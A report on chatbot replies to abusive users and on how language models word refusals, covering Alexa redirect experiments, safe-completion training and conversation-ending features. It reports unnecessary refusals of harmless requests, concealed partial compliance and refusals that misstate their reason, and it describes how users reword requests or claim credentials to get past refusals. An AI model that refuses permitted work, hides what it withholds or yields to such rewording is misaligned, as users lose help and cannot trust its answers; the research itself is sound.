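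These limits were easy to get around. Grok's website didn't check ages, and its app accepted whatever age the user entered. Common Sense Media found that in long conversations, even Good Rudi began using the adult companions' voices and producing explicit content.

Stricter checks also have drawbacks. Some posters in the study of teenagers supported limits on sexual material but objected to losing characters they used for comfort or creative writing. One had relied on an app to manage their mental health and could no longer use it. Another stopped using a platform that asked for a face scan because they feared being hacked or identified.

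## Which replies make abusive users stop

The best evidence on which replies stop abuse comes from an experiment on real users of Amazon's Alexa, which Li, Soylu and Manning (2021) describe in *Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents' Response Strategies against Offensive Users*. Changing the subject roughly halved the share of conversations in which the user was abusive again. How the chatbot worded its objection mattered much less.

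### A test on 13,276 conversations

The chatbot was Stanford University's entry in the Alexa Prize, a competition for university teams. Anyone in the United States who said "let's chat" to an Alexa device reached one of the entries, chosen at random. Between 23 May and 23 August 2020, Stanford's chatbot had 13,276 conversations in which its software detected an offensive remark. More than half of the offensive remarks were sexual.

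When the software detected the first one, it picked a strategy and kept to it for the rest of the conversation. There were four basic replies:

- **Avoidance** politely declined the topic: "I'd rather not talk about that."
- **Asking why** invited the user to reflect: "Why did you say that?"
- **Counter** pointed out that the remark was inappropriate: "That is a very suggestive thing to say."
- **Empathy** sympathised with the user's wish to discuss the topic: "If I could talk about it I would, but I really can't."

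The chatbot could add a redirect, such as "So, who's your favorite musician?" It could also add the user's name. The re-offence rate in the table is the share of conversations in which the user was abusive again after the first reply. The last column covers only the users who re-offended.

| Reply | Conversations | Re-offence rate | Average turns until the next offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking why | 1,755 | 95.2% | 1.05 |
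| Asking why, with name | 836 | 94.7% | 1.33 |
| Avoidance with name | 867 | 93.8% | 1.02 |
| Avoidance | 1,724 | 91.8% | 1.01 |
| Counter with redirect | 1,859 | 47.1% | 6.83 |
| Avoidance with redirect | 1,759 | 46.6% | 7.32 |
| Empathy with redirect | 1,814 | 43.2% | 6.72 |
| Avoidance with name and redirect | 860 | 40.6% | 8.60 |

### What made the difference

Some of these replies differ in only one respect, so comparing them shows the effect of each part. Adding a redirect cut the re-offence rate from 91.8% to 46.6% for plain avoidance, and from 93.8% to 40.6% for avoidance with a name. No other single change moved the rate by more than about 6 percentage points.

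A likely reason is that "I'd rather not talk about that" gives the user nothing to respond to except the refusal, whereas a question about music is easy to answer. Nearly half of the redirected users were abusive again later, but on average it took them about seven turns instead of one. Users who didn't re-offend after avoidance with a redirect kept chatting for another 13.5 turns on average. These longer conversations gave redirected users more chances to re-offend, so the comparison probably understates how much the redirect helped.

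Using the person's name helped only with a redirect, where it lowered the rate from 46.6% to 40.6%. Without a redirect, the rate was slightly higher with the name than without it. Li and colleagues think a name makes people more willing to follow the chatbot to a new topic but doesn't discourage abuse by itself.

Asking users why they had made an abusive remark did about 3 points worse than plain avoidance. The researchers had hoped the question would make users think about what they had said, but it mostly prompted them to repeat it. The researchers never tested the question with a redirect, and they believe this explains most of its poor result.

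The rebuke did no better or worse than avoidance when both came with a redirect. It was much milder than Mitsuku's comebacks or the Osaka robot's anger, so this result is weak evidence about how well those work. The experiment also included no rebuke without a redirect, so it doesn't show whether a firm objection alone would work better than a polite refusal alone.

Empathy did 3.4 points better than avoidance, again with both replies including a redirect. This difference was statistically significant only before correcting for the number of comparisons. The paper's margins of error also seem to be about half as wide as the usual 95% margins, judging by the sample sizes. With the usual margins, the true advantage of empathy could range from almost zero to nearly 7 points.

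### Problems with the experiment

The software recognised abuse by matching words. A remark started the experiment only if it matched or ended in one of 500 common offensive phrases. In a check, this method missed about 36% of offensive remarks, but 92% of the remarks it flagged were offensive. To count re-offences, the researchers used a looser filter that caught every offensive remark in the check, although 17% of what it flagged was harmless. The same filter applied to every strategy, so false alarms can't easily explain a gap of 45 points, but they could matter for the smaller differences.

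The chatbot could use a name only if the user had given one at the start, and people who give their name when asked may be more cooperative in general. Some of the apparent benefit of using names may therefore come from differences between these users and the rest. The redirect doesn't have this problem, because its benefit appears both with and without names.

After a plain avoidance reply, nearly all users who re-offended did so in the next turn, and conversations without another offence ended after 1.08 turns on average. Surprisingly few users stayed and talked about something else, so the pattern may partly reflect how the chatbot handled the turn after a reply with no question in it.

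This also means that the 8% who didn't re-offend after plain avoidance had mostly left. Li and colleagues count a longer polite conversation as a better outcome, and a team competing for good ratings would rather keep those users, but a company that wants less abuse might be happy to lose them.

Competition rules required the researchers to keep customers satisfied, which ruled out jokes, withdrawing affection as a parent might, and telling users that their conversations weren't anonymous. The researchers didn't test a ban or a reply that ended the conversation. They also couldn't collect users' ages, so they couldn't tell how many of the abusers were children. Because they counted conversations rather than users, the results don't show whether someone who was polite after a redirect came back the next day and was abusive again.

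Li and colleagues warn that their own best strategies might lead users to conclude that sexual remarks will go unnoticed in real life too. Alexa has a female voice by default, and a chatbot that moves from a sexual remark to a question about music never says that anything was wrong. But their results also suggest that a chatbot can object first and still deter repeat abuse almost as well. The counter reply, which named the problem before changing the subject, had a re-offence rate only half a point higher than that of avoidance with a redirect. Even allowing for chance, objecting first probably raises the re-offence rate by no more than about 4 points.

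### An earlier test with different results

A smaller experiment with the same chatbot, Chirpy Cardinal, had tested the same strategies earlier in the competition, with quite different results. Paranjape, See and colleagues (2020), whose team included Li, Soylu and Manning, report it in *Neural Generation Meets Real People*, a paper on the whole system.

| Reply | Earlier test | Later test |
|---|---|---|
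| Asking why | 52.0% | 95.2% |
| Asking why, with name | 63.8% | 94.7% |
| Avoidance | 55.4% | 91.8% |
| Avoidance with name | 39.1% | 93.8% |
| Avoidance with redirect | 58.3% | 46.6% |
| Avoidance with name and redirect | 34.6% | 40.6% |
| Counter with redirect | 56.7% | 47.1% |
| Empathy with redirect | 46.1% | 43.2% |

In the earlier test, adding a redirect to plain avoidance didn't help, but adding the person's name helped a great deal, even without a redirect. Asking why did worse than avoidance only when the chatbot also used the person's name. Paranjape and colleagues guessed that hearing their name made people want to defend themselves, which prolonged the argument.

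The earlier paper gives margins of error of 4 to 7 points and no sample sizes, so its smaller differences could be due to chance. But chance can't explain why the re-offence rate for plain avoidance rose from 55% to 92%. The two tests used different lists of offensive phrases, which may account for some of the rise. The later paper doesn't discuss the difference.

In both tests, users re-offended least often after replies that avoided engaging with the abuse, addressed the user by name and redirected the conversation. Empathy also did somewhat better than a rebuke in both tests when each came with a redirect. Only the later test supports the claim that a redirect alone halves abuse. That test was probably much larger, but a developer shouldn't count on so large an effect.

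### Replies that people approve of

Other researchers have asked people to judge replies to abuse, which is easier than measuring whether the abuse stops. For *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*, Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019) drew up 109 typical abusive messages, mostly sexual, from a collection of 600,000 real conversations. They sent these to commercial assistants, older rule-based chatbots, systems trained on data, and adult chatbots that they expected to do badly. They had 472 online workers rate the replies by whether they would be acceptable at work.

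Polite refusals, such as "That is not something I feel compelled to answer," scored highest, with an average of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. Giving no answer scored 0.45, telling the user off scored 0.42, and deliberately changing the subject scored 0.41. Flirting and insulting the user back scored lowest, both at about 0.34.

The best reply also depended on the rater and the message. Raters aged 45 and over ranked jokes last, while those aged 25 to 34 ranked them second. Avoiding a direct answer ranked first as a reply to a sexual demand but tenth as a reply to a question about the system's gender or sexuality.

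In Li and colleagues' experiment, 92% of users re-offended after plain avoidance, the closest match to a polite refusal. Changing the subject worked far better there but was only moderately popular with the raters. The two studies' versions of changing the subject match only loosely, because one of the rated examples was "We were discussing you, not me", which is less inviting than a question about music. The raters may still have been right about what is appropriate at work, but they weren't judging whether a reply would stop the abuse. Cercas Curry and Rieser wrote that the ultimate test had to come from people using the system.

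Chin, Molefi and Yi (2020), in *Empathy Is All You Need*, measured how abusers felt. They assigned 98 participants to insult, threaten or swear at three voice assistants in turn. One avoided the abuse, one responded with empathy and one counter-attacked. Participants felt less angry and more guilty with the empathetic assistant than with either of the others. They also considered the assistant that avoided the abuse the least appropriate, although onlookers in the previous study had favoured polite refusals.

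Chin and colleagues measured guilt because it may discourage aggression. But they had told their participants to be abusive, so the study couldn't show whether guilt would make a real abuser stop. Empathetic replies did slightly better in both Alexa tests, which is consistent with guilt discouraging abuse but doesn't prove it.

A reply can also work but be unpopular. *If You Ask Nicely* (2018) had 20 adults try an assistant that rejected impolite commands. According to *Excuse Me, Robot* (2020), people rebuked for leaving out "please" said it more often afterwards but liked the assistant less. These users had to be polite to get what they wanted. The Alexa chatbot's rebuke had no such consequence for the abuser, which may be why it achieved so little.

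Another reason not to judge replies by re-offence rates alone is that a reply can do well on that measure and still seem to condone what the user said (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021, *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*). For example, the words "If I could talk about it I would" in the Alexa chatbot's empathetic line suggest that only a rule is stopping the chatbot from joining in.

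Commercial assistants used to give more flirtatious replies. UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, named its 2019 report *I'd Blush If I Could* after Siri's old reply to users who called it a "bitch". Siri also answered "Who's your daddy?" with "You are", according to KTVU's *UN report highlights gender bias in AI personal assistants*. The companies had dropped some of the most flirtatious replies after online petitions in late 2017. CBS News' *Hey Siri, Stop Perpetuating Sexist Stereotypes, UN Says* reports that UNESCO thought Siri came across as a woman who was "tolerant and occasionally inviting of male sexual advances". The World Economic Forum's *Hey Siri, you're sexist, finds UN report on gendered technology* (2019) adds that the researchers saw this as normalising harassment.

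UNESCO objected to flirtatious replies because of what they teach people about women. Neither Alexa test included a flirtatious reply, so there is no re-offence rate to compare. The rate would probably be high, since a flirtatious reply rewards users who make sexual remarks to get a playful answer.

### What is known about language models

Chirpy Cardinal used an early language model for parts of its conversation, but people wrote its replies to abuse by hand. No published experiment seems to have tried different replies on abusive users of a modern assistant and counted how many were abusive again. Several studies from 2026 address the question indirectly.

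Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, analysed 777,453 English conversations with 25 language models, held between April and August 2023 on a service where people try out and compare models. They used a list of phrases to detect hostility, defined broadly to include jailbreak commands and sexual pressure. After replies containing an apology, 3.16% of users' next messages matched the list, compared with 1.66% after other replies.

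Hostile messages were also more likely after refusals. After accounting for factors such as reply length and the user's previous hostility, Zeng and colleagues found that the odds of a hostile message were 1.25 times as high after an apology and 1.72 times as high after a refusal. They identified hostility by matching phrases, and only about 40% of the matches were genuinely hostile, but a separate moderation tool produced a similar pattern.

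Kireyev's logs point the same way. Complaints made up 8.1% of non-blank messages after a refusal but only 1.0% after the model had complied.

These correlations don't show that apologising provokes people. Models often apologise because they have made a mistake, and the mistake itself may anger the user. In a sample that Zeng and colleagues checked, over half of the genuine apologies deflected without fixing anything. They recommend treating such an apology as a sign that the answer needs improving, and say that only an experiment could establish whether apologies cause hostility.

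Comparing models also doesn't show which replies make abusive users stop, because some models attracted more hostile users than others. The share of conversations containing harassment was 13 times as high for the most abused model as for the least abused one, but most of the variation between models was already present in users' first messages, before the model had replied.

The findings suggest that redirecting the user to a new topic won't always work. The Alexa users had asked for a chat, so the topic mattered little to them. Someone who swears at an assistant because its code doesn't run wants working code, and a question about their favourite musician would make things worse. For that person, the equivalent of a redirect is probably another attempt at the task.

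In a newer study, *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) invited Reddit users whose toxic comments moderators had removed to talk with a chatbot built on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The experiment had 893 participants, including a control group that didn't chat. In the first wave, the chatbot quoted the removed comment and asked, "Why do you think you wrote that?" Many people defended themselves or found the chatbot condescending, and 29% of the conversations included hostility.

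For the second wave, the researchers made the chatbot more casual and had it open with a broader question about either what makes online conversations productive or something the person wasn't proud of. Hostility fell to 11%, and the share of conversations with some self-reflection rose from 12% to 34%. But the researchers didn't assign people to waves at random. They had also changed the invitation, which 20% of people accepted in the first wave and 9% in the second, so the first wave may have attracted more people who wanted an argument.

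Neither wave significantly reduced participants' toxic behaviour on Reddit over the following four weeks, compared with the control group, even though some had expressed remorse or thanked the chatbot for its advice. The participants' abuse was aimed at other people, and changing that habit is harder than staying polite for one conversation. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about studies that measure only guilt or good intentions.

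Current assistants respond to abuse in very different ways. In July 2026, Guey, Zhang and colleagues sent eight models harmless requests about coding, facts, planning and writing (*How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, 2026). Over five messages, the scripted user went from neutral to frustrated to persistently abusive. The researchers ran 48 of these conversations with each model and examined the final replies.

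Grok 4.5 objected to the user's tone in 75% of its final replies and did some work on the task in 92%. GPT-5.5 was similar, at 75% and 79%. Claude Fable 5 objected in 98% and always said it was still available to help, but it did some work on the task in only 15%. Gemini 3.1 Pro never objected to the tone, and half of its final replies only announced that it was leaving or would not continue.

An objection followed by more work resembles the Alexa chatbot's rebuke with a redirect, because it gives the user something else to respond to. An objection followed only by an offer of help is closer to plain avoidance. If the later Alexa result also held for these models, Grok 4.5's approach would lead to less repeated abuse than Claude Fable 5's. Guey and colleagues' experiment can't test this, because the script sent all five messages regardless of the model's replies.

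## How language models are taught to word a refusal

The eight assistants in Guey and colleagues' test answered the same abuse very differently, presumably in part because of how their developers trained them. Training also shapes how a model words an ordinary refusal. OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents on how their models should behave, and both now want a model to say openly when it is declining, without talking down to the user.

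### What developers ask for

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks rules by how easily people can change them. Nobody can override the top rules in a conversation, such as those against contributing to catastrophic harm. Other OpenAI rules rank next, followed by instructions from the developer of an app and then the user's own. The lowest level consists of guidelines that context alone can set aside. For example, someone who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. OpenAI puts as many rules as possible at this level because it doesn't want to be paternalistic.

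Some refusals are meant to be negotiable and others should hold whatever the user argues, but the user may see only "I can't do that" in either case. People seem to resent a restriction more when they think it might be lifted, so a model could probably save some users trouble by indicating which limits are fixed.

If a model can't carry out an instruction, OpenAI wants it to say so explicitly and then attempt the rest of the task. This rule appears in a passage about requests beyond the model's abilities, but its wording is broad enough to cover safety refusals. OpenAI also promises ChatGPT users transparency about the important rules and the reasons for them. It provides this mainly by publishing its Model Spec, so a short refusal can meet the promise, even though few refused users will read a long policy document.

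OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record several later changes. In September 2025 the company replaced the Spec's refusal style with "safe completion", which it expected to make replies near safety limits more helpful and transparent. In December it added principles for users aged 13 to 17, under which a model should refuse violent or sexualised immersive roleplay and offer safer alternatives when it detects a credible risk. An update to one ChatGPT model in March 2026 reduced "unnecessary dead ends" and caveats. In August 2026 OpenAI added a section to the Spec called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

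Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude may decline all or part of a task without giving its reasons, but should make clear that it is declining. The constitution rules out presenting a deliberately weaker answer as Claude's best. It also warns against lecturing people who haven't asked for moral advice, adding needless caveats and assuming bad intentions.

These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models don't always follow them. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI calls the Spec partly a description of its models and partly a target for them.

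### From yes-or-no refusals to safe completions

Until recently, OpenAI trained its models to judge whether a request was acceptable and then either comply in full or refuse outright. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, OpenAI researchers Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how this could go wrong. They sent the company's o3 model two requests for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise, but replied that it couldn't help with the one that began "Tell me how to". In this case, a refused user could have got all the details by changing the tone of the request.

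Safe-completion training shifts attention from what the user seems to intend to what the reply would contain. It has two stages. In the first, the researchers give a reasoning model a request together with the relevant safety policy, and record its reasoning and its reply. They discard unsafe replies and train the new model to produce the remaining ones without seeing the policy. The model learns to choose among three kinds of reply:

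- **Direct answer.** The request is harmless, so the model answers it fully.
- **Safe completion.** Some of the content is restricted, so the model gives general guidance that nobody could act on directly.
- **Refusal with redirection.** The model can't safely help even in part, so it courteously declines, gives a brief reason and suggests alternatives.

The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out replies and automatic graders score them. One grader gives each reply a safety score *s* and another a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

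r = h × s.

The scores below are invented, but they show how the formula works.

| Reply to a request for dangerous instructions | Helpfulness (h) | Safety (s) | Reward (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| A detailed answer with a minor violation | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| A refusal with a reason and useful alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

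The fuller of the last two refusals receives six times the reward of the other, whereas a reward based only on whether the model had correctly refused would score them equally. A reply can count as helpful by doing what the user asked or by serving the user's wider interests. The second category includes "transparent, well-reasoned refusals", so training pushes the model to explain why it is refusing.

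OpenAI also rewrote its policy on wrongdoing to fit the new method. The test used to be whether the user was seeking advice on committing a crime, and is now whether the reply would make the crime materially easier. For instance, the model can now answer a question about car thieves' most effective strategies with a broad overview of well-known methods. If the user states a clear intention to hurt someone, however, the model should politely refuse to give even information that it could give to anyone else.

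Yuan and colleagues sent the engineering-style request to GPT-5, the first model with this training. It declined to give the specific figures and explained that they could enable harm. It then pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers.

The researchers tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four replies to each. One comparison used two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion version was safer on "dual-use" requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe on requests that were clearly benign or clearly malicious. Across the researchers' comparisons, safe-completion models also gave more helpful replies, and their mistakes were less serious.

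None of these measures covers what the user does next. Both graders are given only the prompt and the reply, so a refusal that the user accepts can get the same reward as one that leads the user to spend an hour rewording the request.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work on replacing bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives. Its own method is designed to improve what the model writes when it refuses, without changing whether it refuses.

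### How people rate refusals

Wester and colleagues provided early evidence in 2024 that the wording of a refusal matters. People found brief refusals without justification more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant than informative ones, according to a summary of the work in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

Zheng and colleagues used similar categories in their study, which supplied the first section's figures on partial compliance. Their American participants each rated eight replies on 7-point scales. They rated partial compliance above explanations, explanations slightly above redirects, and flat refusals below all three. But they liked full compliance more than any refusal, even when told to imagine a malicious motive. Their ratings depended most on whether the reply matched what they expected, and the motive by itself made almost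 no difference.

In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) studied people making their own requests on Chatbot Arena, a website where users send a prompt to two models and choose the better reply or declare a tie. He trained a classifier to sort the replies in 49,938 comparisons. He distinguished "technical" refusals, which cite the model's limitations, such as having no access to live data, from "ethical" ones, which are based on safety, law or morality.

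| Type of reply | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Answer with an ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

A refusal can count as ethical without containing any moral language, so the categories don't show that users penalize preaching. For example, "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that request" counts as an ethical refusal if the user asked how to hack a computer. The two kinds of refusal also answer different requests. Someone who asks for today's gold price can see why a model without live data can't provide it, whereas someone who wants a rude joke may see no good reason for a refusal.

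Many of the ethical refusals seem to have been unnecessary. Pasch found that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag 70% of the prompts that led to them. The unflagged prompts included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Refusals of these prompts won 7% of the time, compared with 11% for flagged prompts and 15% for prompts flagged as illegal.

Ethical refusals that were one standard deviation longer had a win rate 9 percentage points higher, after accounting for which models were competing. Refusals that stayed closer to the topic of the prompt also did slightly better. But a long refusal might contain a reason, a useful alternative or a moral lecture, and the analysis can't show which of these people liked.

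Explanations may also lose their effect when repeated. Nahar and colleagues showed 599 American adults 18 questions with pre-written AI answers, some true and some false. In four of the five groups, either two or four of the answers were refusals. Some participants saw only "I'm unable to answer that question", while others also read that the AI had found too little or conflicting information. All participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5.

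Among participants who saw two refusals, adding a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. Among those who saw four, the increase was only from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not statistically significant. Participants who saw four explained refusals read each of the two stock reasons twice, so they may have tired of the repetition more than of the refusals. Participants recognised that the false answers were less accurate than the true ones, but still scored them above even the best-received refusals.

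These refusals were due to missing knowledge, and people may react differently to refusals based on a safety rule. If the result also applies to safety refusals, explanations would help least with people who keep retrying, because they will see many more refusals than anyone else.

Ratings like these give developers a reason to avoid the dull refusals suggested earlier for people who provoke chatbots for fun. A model trained to win Arena comparisons would learn to refuse less often, or to write longer and more personal refusals. This might please most users but also make provoking the chatbot more fun.

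Much of the scoring during training comes from reward models, which replace human judges with automatic scoring. Their scores can differ from users' preferences. Zheng and colleagues tested five reward models, along with GPT-4o as a judge, and found that they often ranked partial compliance last among the refusals. Several gave flat refusals the top score when the motive was malicious. This may help explain why partial compliance was uncommon in the replies of the nine language models the researchers also tested.

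### Writers and people seeking support

Interviews show that people can react very differently to the same words. In *Beyond Compliance* (2026), Qin, Fan and colleagues had a chatbot refuse harmless requests from 22 creative writers, such as to outline a story. The researchers wanted to know whether refusals could make writers think about how much they rely on AI. Each refusal explained what the AI lacked and why the request was inappropriate, and suggested three other activities. The writers read these refusals in five tones, from standard and humorous to openly critical.

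Writers who thought of AI as a tool preferred plain, factual explanations, and some felt that judgements about their request were "scolding". Others, who wanted a collaborator, found such judgements "caring" as long as they weren't personal attacks. A few liked the criticism. One compared it to having someone question their ability, which made them "want to take up the challenge" by doing the writing themselves. The same feeling could lead someone trying to beat the chatbot to attempt another jailbreak.

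*Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied people who use chatbots for mental health support. It surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Of the 32 users, 13 had experienced a refusal while seeking support.

Several users described refusals as the sudden loss of a relationship. One became angry and sad because the refusal felt like losing a friend. Another mentioned that a single drink now made him tired, and the chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. He had wanted to talk about getting older and found the referral "infantilizing". He would have preferred the chatbot to check whether it had understood him.

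One woman felt ashamed when a chatbot told her that she had brought up something inappropriate, but she came to dislike gentle changes of subject even more. She called them "camouflage" because they made it hard to work out what was going on, and she preferred a blunt refusal that she could recognise. The ratings that Zheng and colleagues collected would not have predicted this, perhaps because their participants saw each type of refusal only once, while someone who talks to a chatbot every day has time to learn what its evasions look like.

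The professionals in the survey rated refusals slightly more helpful than the users did, averaging 4.07 against 3.64 on a 7-point scale. Together, the two groups thought the long-term effects were better than the immediate ones. One user was angry at being told to seek help but later decided that ChatGPT had been right, a change that a rating taken a few seconds after the refusal would have missed.

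### Liking a refusal and accepting it

Hardly any of this research measures whether people try again after a refusal. Participants in the experiments by Zheng and colleagues and by Nahar and colleagues rated fixed replies and could not send another request. Pasch excluded multi-turn conversations, partly because later turns might include jailbreak attempts. This makes his comparisons cleaner but leaves out users' attempts to overcome a refusal, the behaviour most relevant to this report.

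In interviews with writers, Qin and colleagues defined accepting a refusal as being willing to reflect on it instead of wanting to ignore or bypass it, for example by using a different AI. They recorded what writers said they would do but did not count actual attempts to bypass a refusal. One person in the mental health study reported switching from ChatGPT to Gemini after a refusal. Someone looking only at ChatGPT's logs might conclude that this person had accepted the refusal.

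Ratings are a poor guide to whether users will retry, because a pleasant refusal could make retries more or less likely. It might offer an alternative that satisfies the user, or its friendliness might suggest that the chatbot can be persuaded. Kireyev studied logs of what people typed after a refusal, but the wording of the refusals was not assigned at random, so differences in how people responded may reflect differences in their requests. Tang and colleagues note that current designs offer little guidance on how to handle a user who pushes back.

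### Explaining a refusal without giving directions

The main reason to explain a refusal is to help people who have done nothing wrong. Pasch's results suggest that they receive a large share of refusals. If they know the reason, they can correct a misunderstanding, ask for something slightly different or look elsewhere. Otherwise they have to guess, and repeated guessing looks much like an attempt to get round the rules.

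One argument against explaining a refusal is that the explanation can help a determined user reword the request, as Gandalf's refusals helped its players. If o3 had explained that the request it refused sounded like instructions for a weapon, the user would have known to make it sound like homework. This risk is an inference, since none of the rating studies checked whether explanations led to more successful rewording.

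An explanation probably gives away more when it describes the user's wording than when it describes the withheld content. "Your message mentions explosives" identifies a trigger the user can remove. "I don't give working instructions for setting off explosives" identifies the withheld content, so a politer request for it should get the same answer. Safe-completion training should therefore make explanations less risky, provided the model actually judges the content of its reply and not the tone of the request.

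GPT-5's reply about pyrotechnics introduced some of its advice with the words "If you're working on a permitted, professional display". A determined user might take this as a clue and come back claiming to have a licence. The claim shouldn't help if the figures are too dangerous to give to anyone, but it might if the model gives more detail to users who say they are professionals.

Keeping the general rules secret would achieve little, because OpenAI publishes them and determined users have the most reason to read them. The details of what a filter detects are more sensitive. Anthropic allows Claude to decline without giving its reasons, and OpenAI's rule about being explicit has an exception for protecting confidential information. Under either company's rules, a model can therefore say that it is withholding something without revealing exactly what triggered the refusal.

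### Hiding a refusal

In the form of partial compliance that Zheng and colleagues tested, the model never admits to refusing, which avoids the problem of explanations. They say this creates an "illusion of compliance". Its defenders could argue that users who don't notice a restriction have no reason to feel reactance or to treat the model as an opponent to beat. The researchers also cite work in linguistics and social psychology on how people give each other vague answers to be polite.

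The objection is that the user may rely on an answer without knowing it is incomplete. Suppose a woman asks how a particular scam works because she wants to check whether her father has fallen for it. The chatbot describes the scam vaguely and leaves out the step that would help her recognise it. She compares the description with what her father has told her, finds no match and stops worrying. A flat refusal would have annoyed her, but she would have known to ask somebody else.

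User ratings are unlikely to reveal this problem. Participants in the study rated partial compliance above flat refusal on every positive measure, including transparency, although only the flat refusal disclosed what was happening. They presumably judged how forthcoming the reply seemed, and had no way to check what it left out.

Users who discover the practice may start to doubt complete answers too. If they suspect that every general answer hides a better one, they have a reason to keep pressing even when the model has nothing to add. This is speculation, but it fits the complaint about "camouflage", which came from a person who had used chatbots long enough to notice the pattern.

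A refusal can also hide its real reason. The same woman liked a message from Replika that apologised and said it was "still learning how to talk about this topic". The message attributes the refusal to the system's limits, so it doesn't make the user feel at fault. Arena users were likewise more tolerant of technical refusals. But the message is misleading if the company has chosen to prohibit the topic. It also suggests that the chatbot may be able to help later, which gives the user a reason to try again.

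Anthropic's rule against passing off a weaker answer as Claude's best clearly forbids the scam reply. OpenAI's rule about being explicit supports the same conclusion, though it is less clear where the boundary lies for safe completions. Yuan and colleagues describe the middle kind of reply as general guidance and don't say whether the model must mention what it has left out. A broad overview of how car thieves operate answers a general question on the subject, but a model that gives the same overview without comment to a user who asked for step-by-step instructions has hidden a refusal.

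A model could partially comply openly, by giving the general answer and adding one sentence to say that it has left out the operational details. Zheng and colleagues didn't test this version, so it isn't known how much of partial compliance's popularity depends on the concealment and how much on the useful information.

### One request in four wordings

Suppose a user asks, "What methods do car thieves use most, and how exactly do you carry each one out?" There have been thefts on his street, but he doesn't mention this. The model decides to withhold the working instructions, and could say so in any of these ways:

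- **Flat:** "I can't help with that."
- **Moralising:** "Car theft is a crime that hurts innocent people. Please think about why you want to know this."
- **Emotional:** "It upsets me that you would ask me this. Please don't make me part of it."
- **Brief, with an alternative:** "I won't explain how to carry out a theft, but I can outline the common methods and how to protect your car. Where do you usually park?"

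No study has compared these four replies. The table separates what related research has found from what seems likely to follow.

| Wording | Evidence | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | People rate it worst of the common refusals. Most abusive Alexa users re-offended after a plain "I'd rather not talk about that." | It would frustrate the worried car owner and give someone seeking a reaction little to enjoy. |
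| Moralising | Some writers found judgements of their requests scolding and others found them caring. Blunt orders made people angrier than polite advice did. | The car owner would feel accused and might argue. A provoker might try for a longer lecture. |
| Emotional | Pleading robots made some adults hold back. Many children enjoyed a robot's anger or found it interesting. | It might stop a thoughtless user once. It would attract people who want to upset the chatbot. |
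| Brief, with an alternative | People rate refusals that offer something else above flat ones. A redirect halved repeat abuse in one Alexa test but not in an earlier one. | The car owner would probably take the offer. A thief would get no working instructions. |

The last reply offers most of what the car owner needs, which gives it an advantage unrelated to tone. An experiment comparing it with the other three would have to give the same information in all four. Otherwise, it couldn't show whether people had responded to the wording or to the help.

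That reply may also be wrong for a player. "I won't explain how to carry out a theft" gives the player a precise target, and the friendly question about parking makes it easy to keep talking and approach the topic from another angle. The flat refusal gives a player less to work with, but it is also less helpful to the car owner.

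## Ending the conversation, warnings and bans

Users can usually send another message after a refusal, however the model words it. Some services also end the chat, suspend access for a few days or ban the account. This could work on people who enjoy any reply, angry or dull, because they need access to keep sending insults. How well it works probably depends on how much the user loses, and the best-known of these measures takes away very little.

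### How Claude ends a chat

In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end conversations in its consumer apps. The process has four steps:

1. The user keeps abusing Claude or asking for something harmful. Anthropic's examples of harmful requests include sexual content involving minors and information that would enable large-scale violence.
2. Claude refuses and tries several times to steer the conversation somewhere productive.
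3. If that fails and there seems no hope of a useful exchange, Claude may end the chat. Anthropic tells it not to do this when someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.
4. The user can't add anything to that chat. Their other chats still work, and they can immediately start a new one or go back, edit an earlier message and continue from there.

Claude can also end a chat because the user asks it to.

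Anthropic lets users edit earlier messages after the model ends a conversation, so that people don't lose long conversations they care about. Editing also helps a user who has spent an hour leading the model toward a forbidden request, because they can return to a message from before the model ended the conversation.

The feature is so lenient partly because Anthropic built it mainly for the model's sake. In tests before the release of Opus 4, the model showed a strong preference against harmful tasks and "a pattern of apparent distress" when real users sought harmful content. It also tended to end simulated conversations of this kind when it could. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether Claude has moral status (whether its interests matter for their own sake) and presents the feature as a precaution with little downside in case it does.

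If Claude can suffer, the feature helps whenever it stops an abusive exchange, even if the user feels no regret. But the benefit also depends on what the user does next, because continuing the abuse in a new chat subjects the model to the same treatment again.

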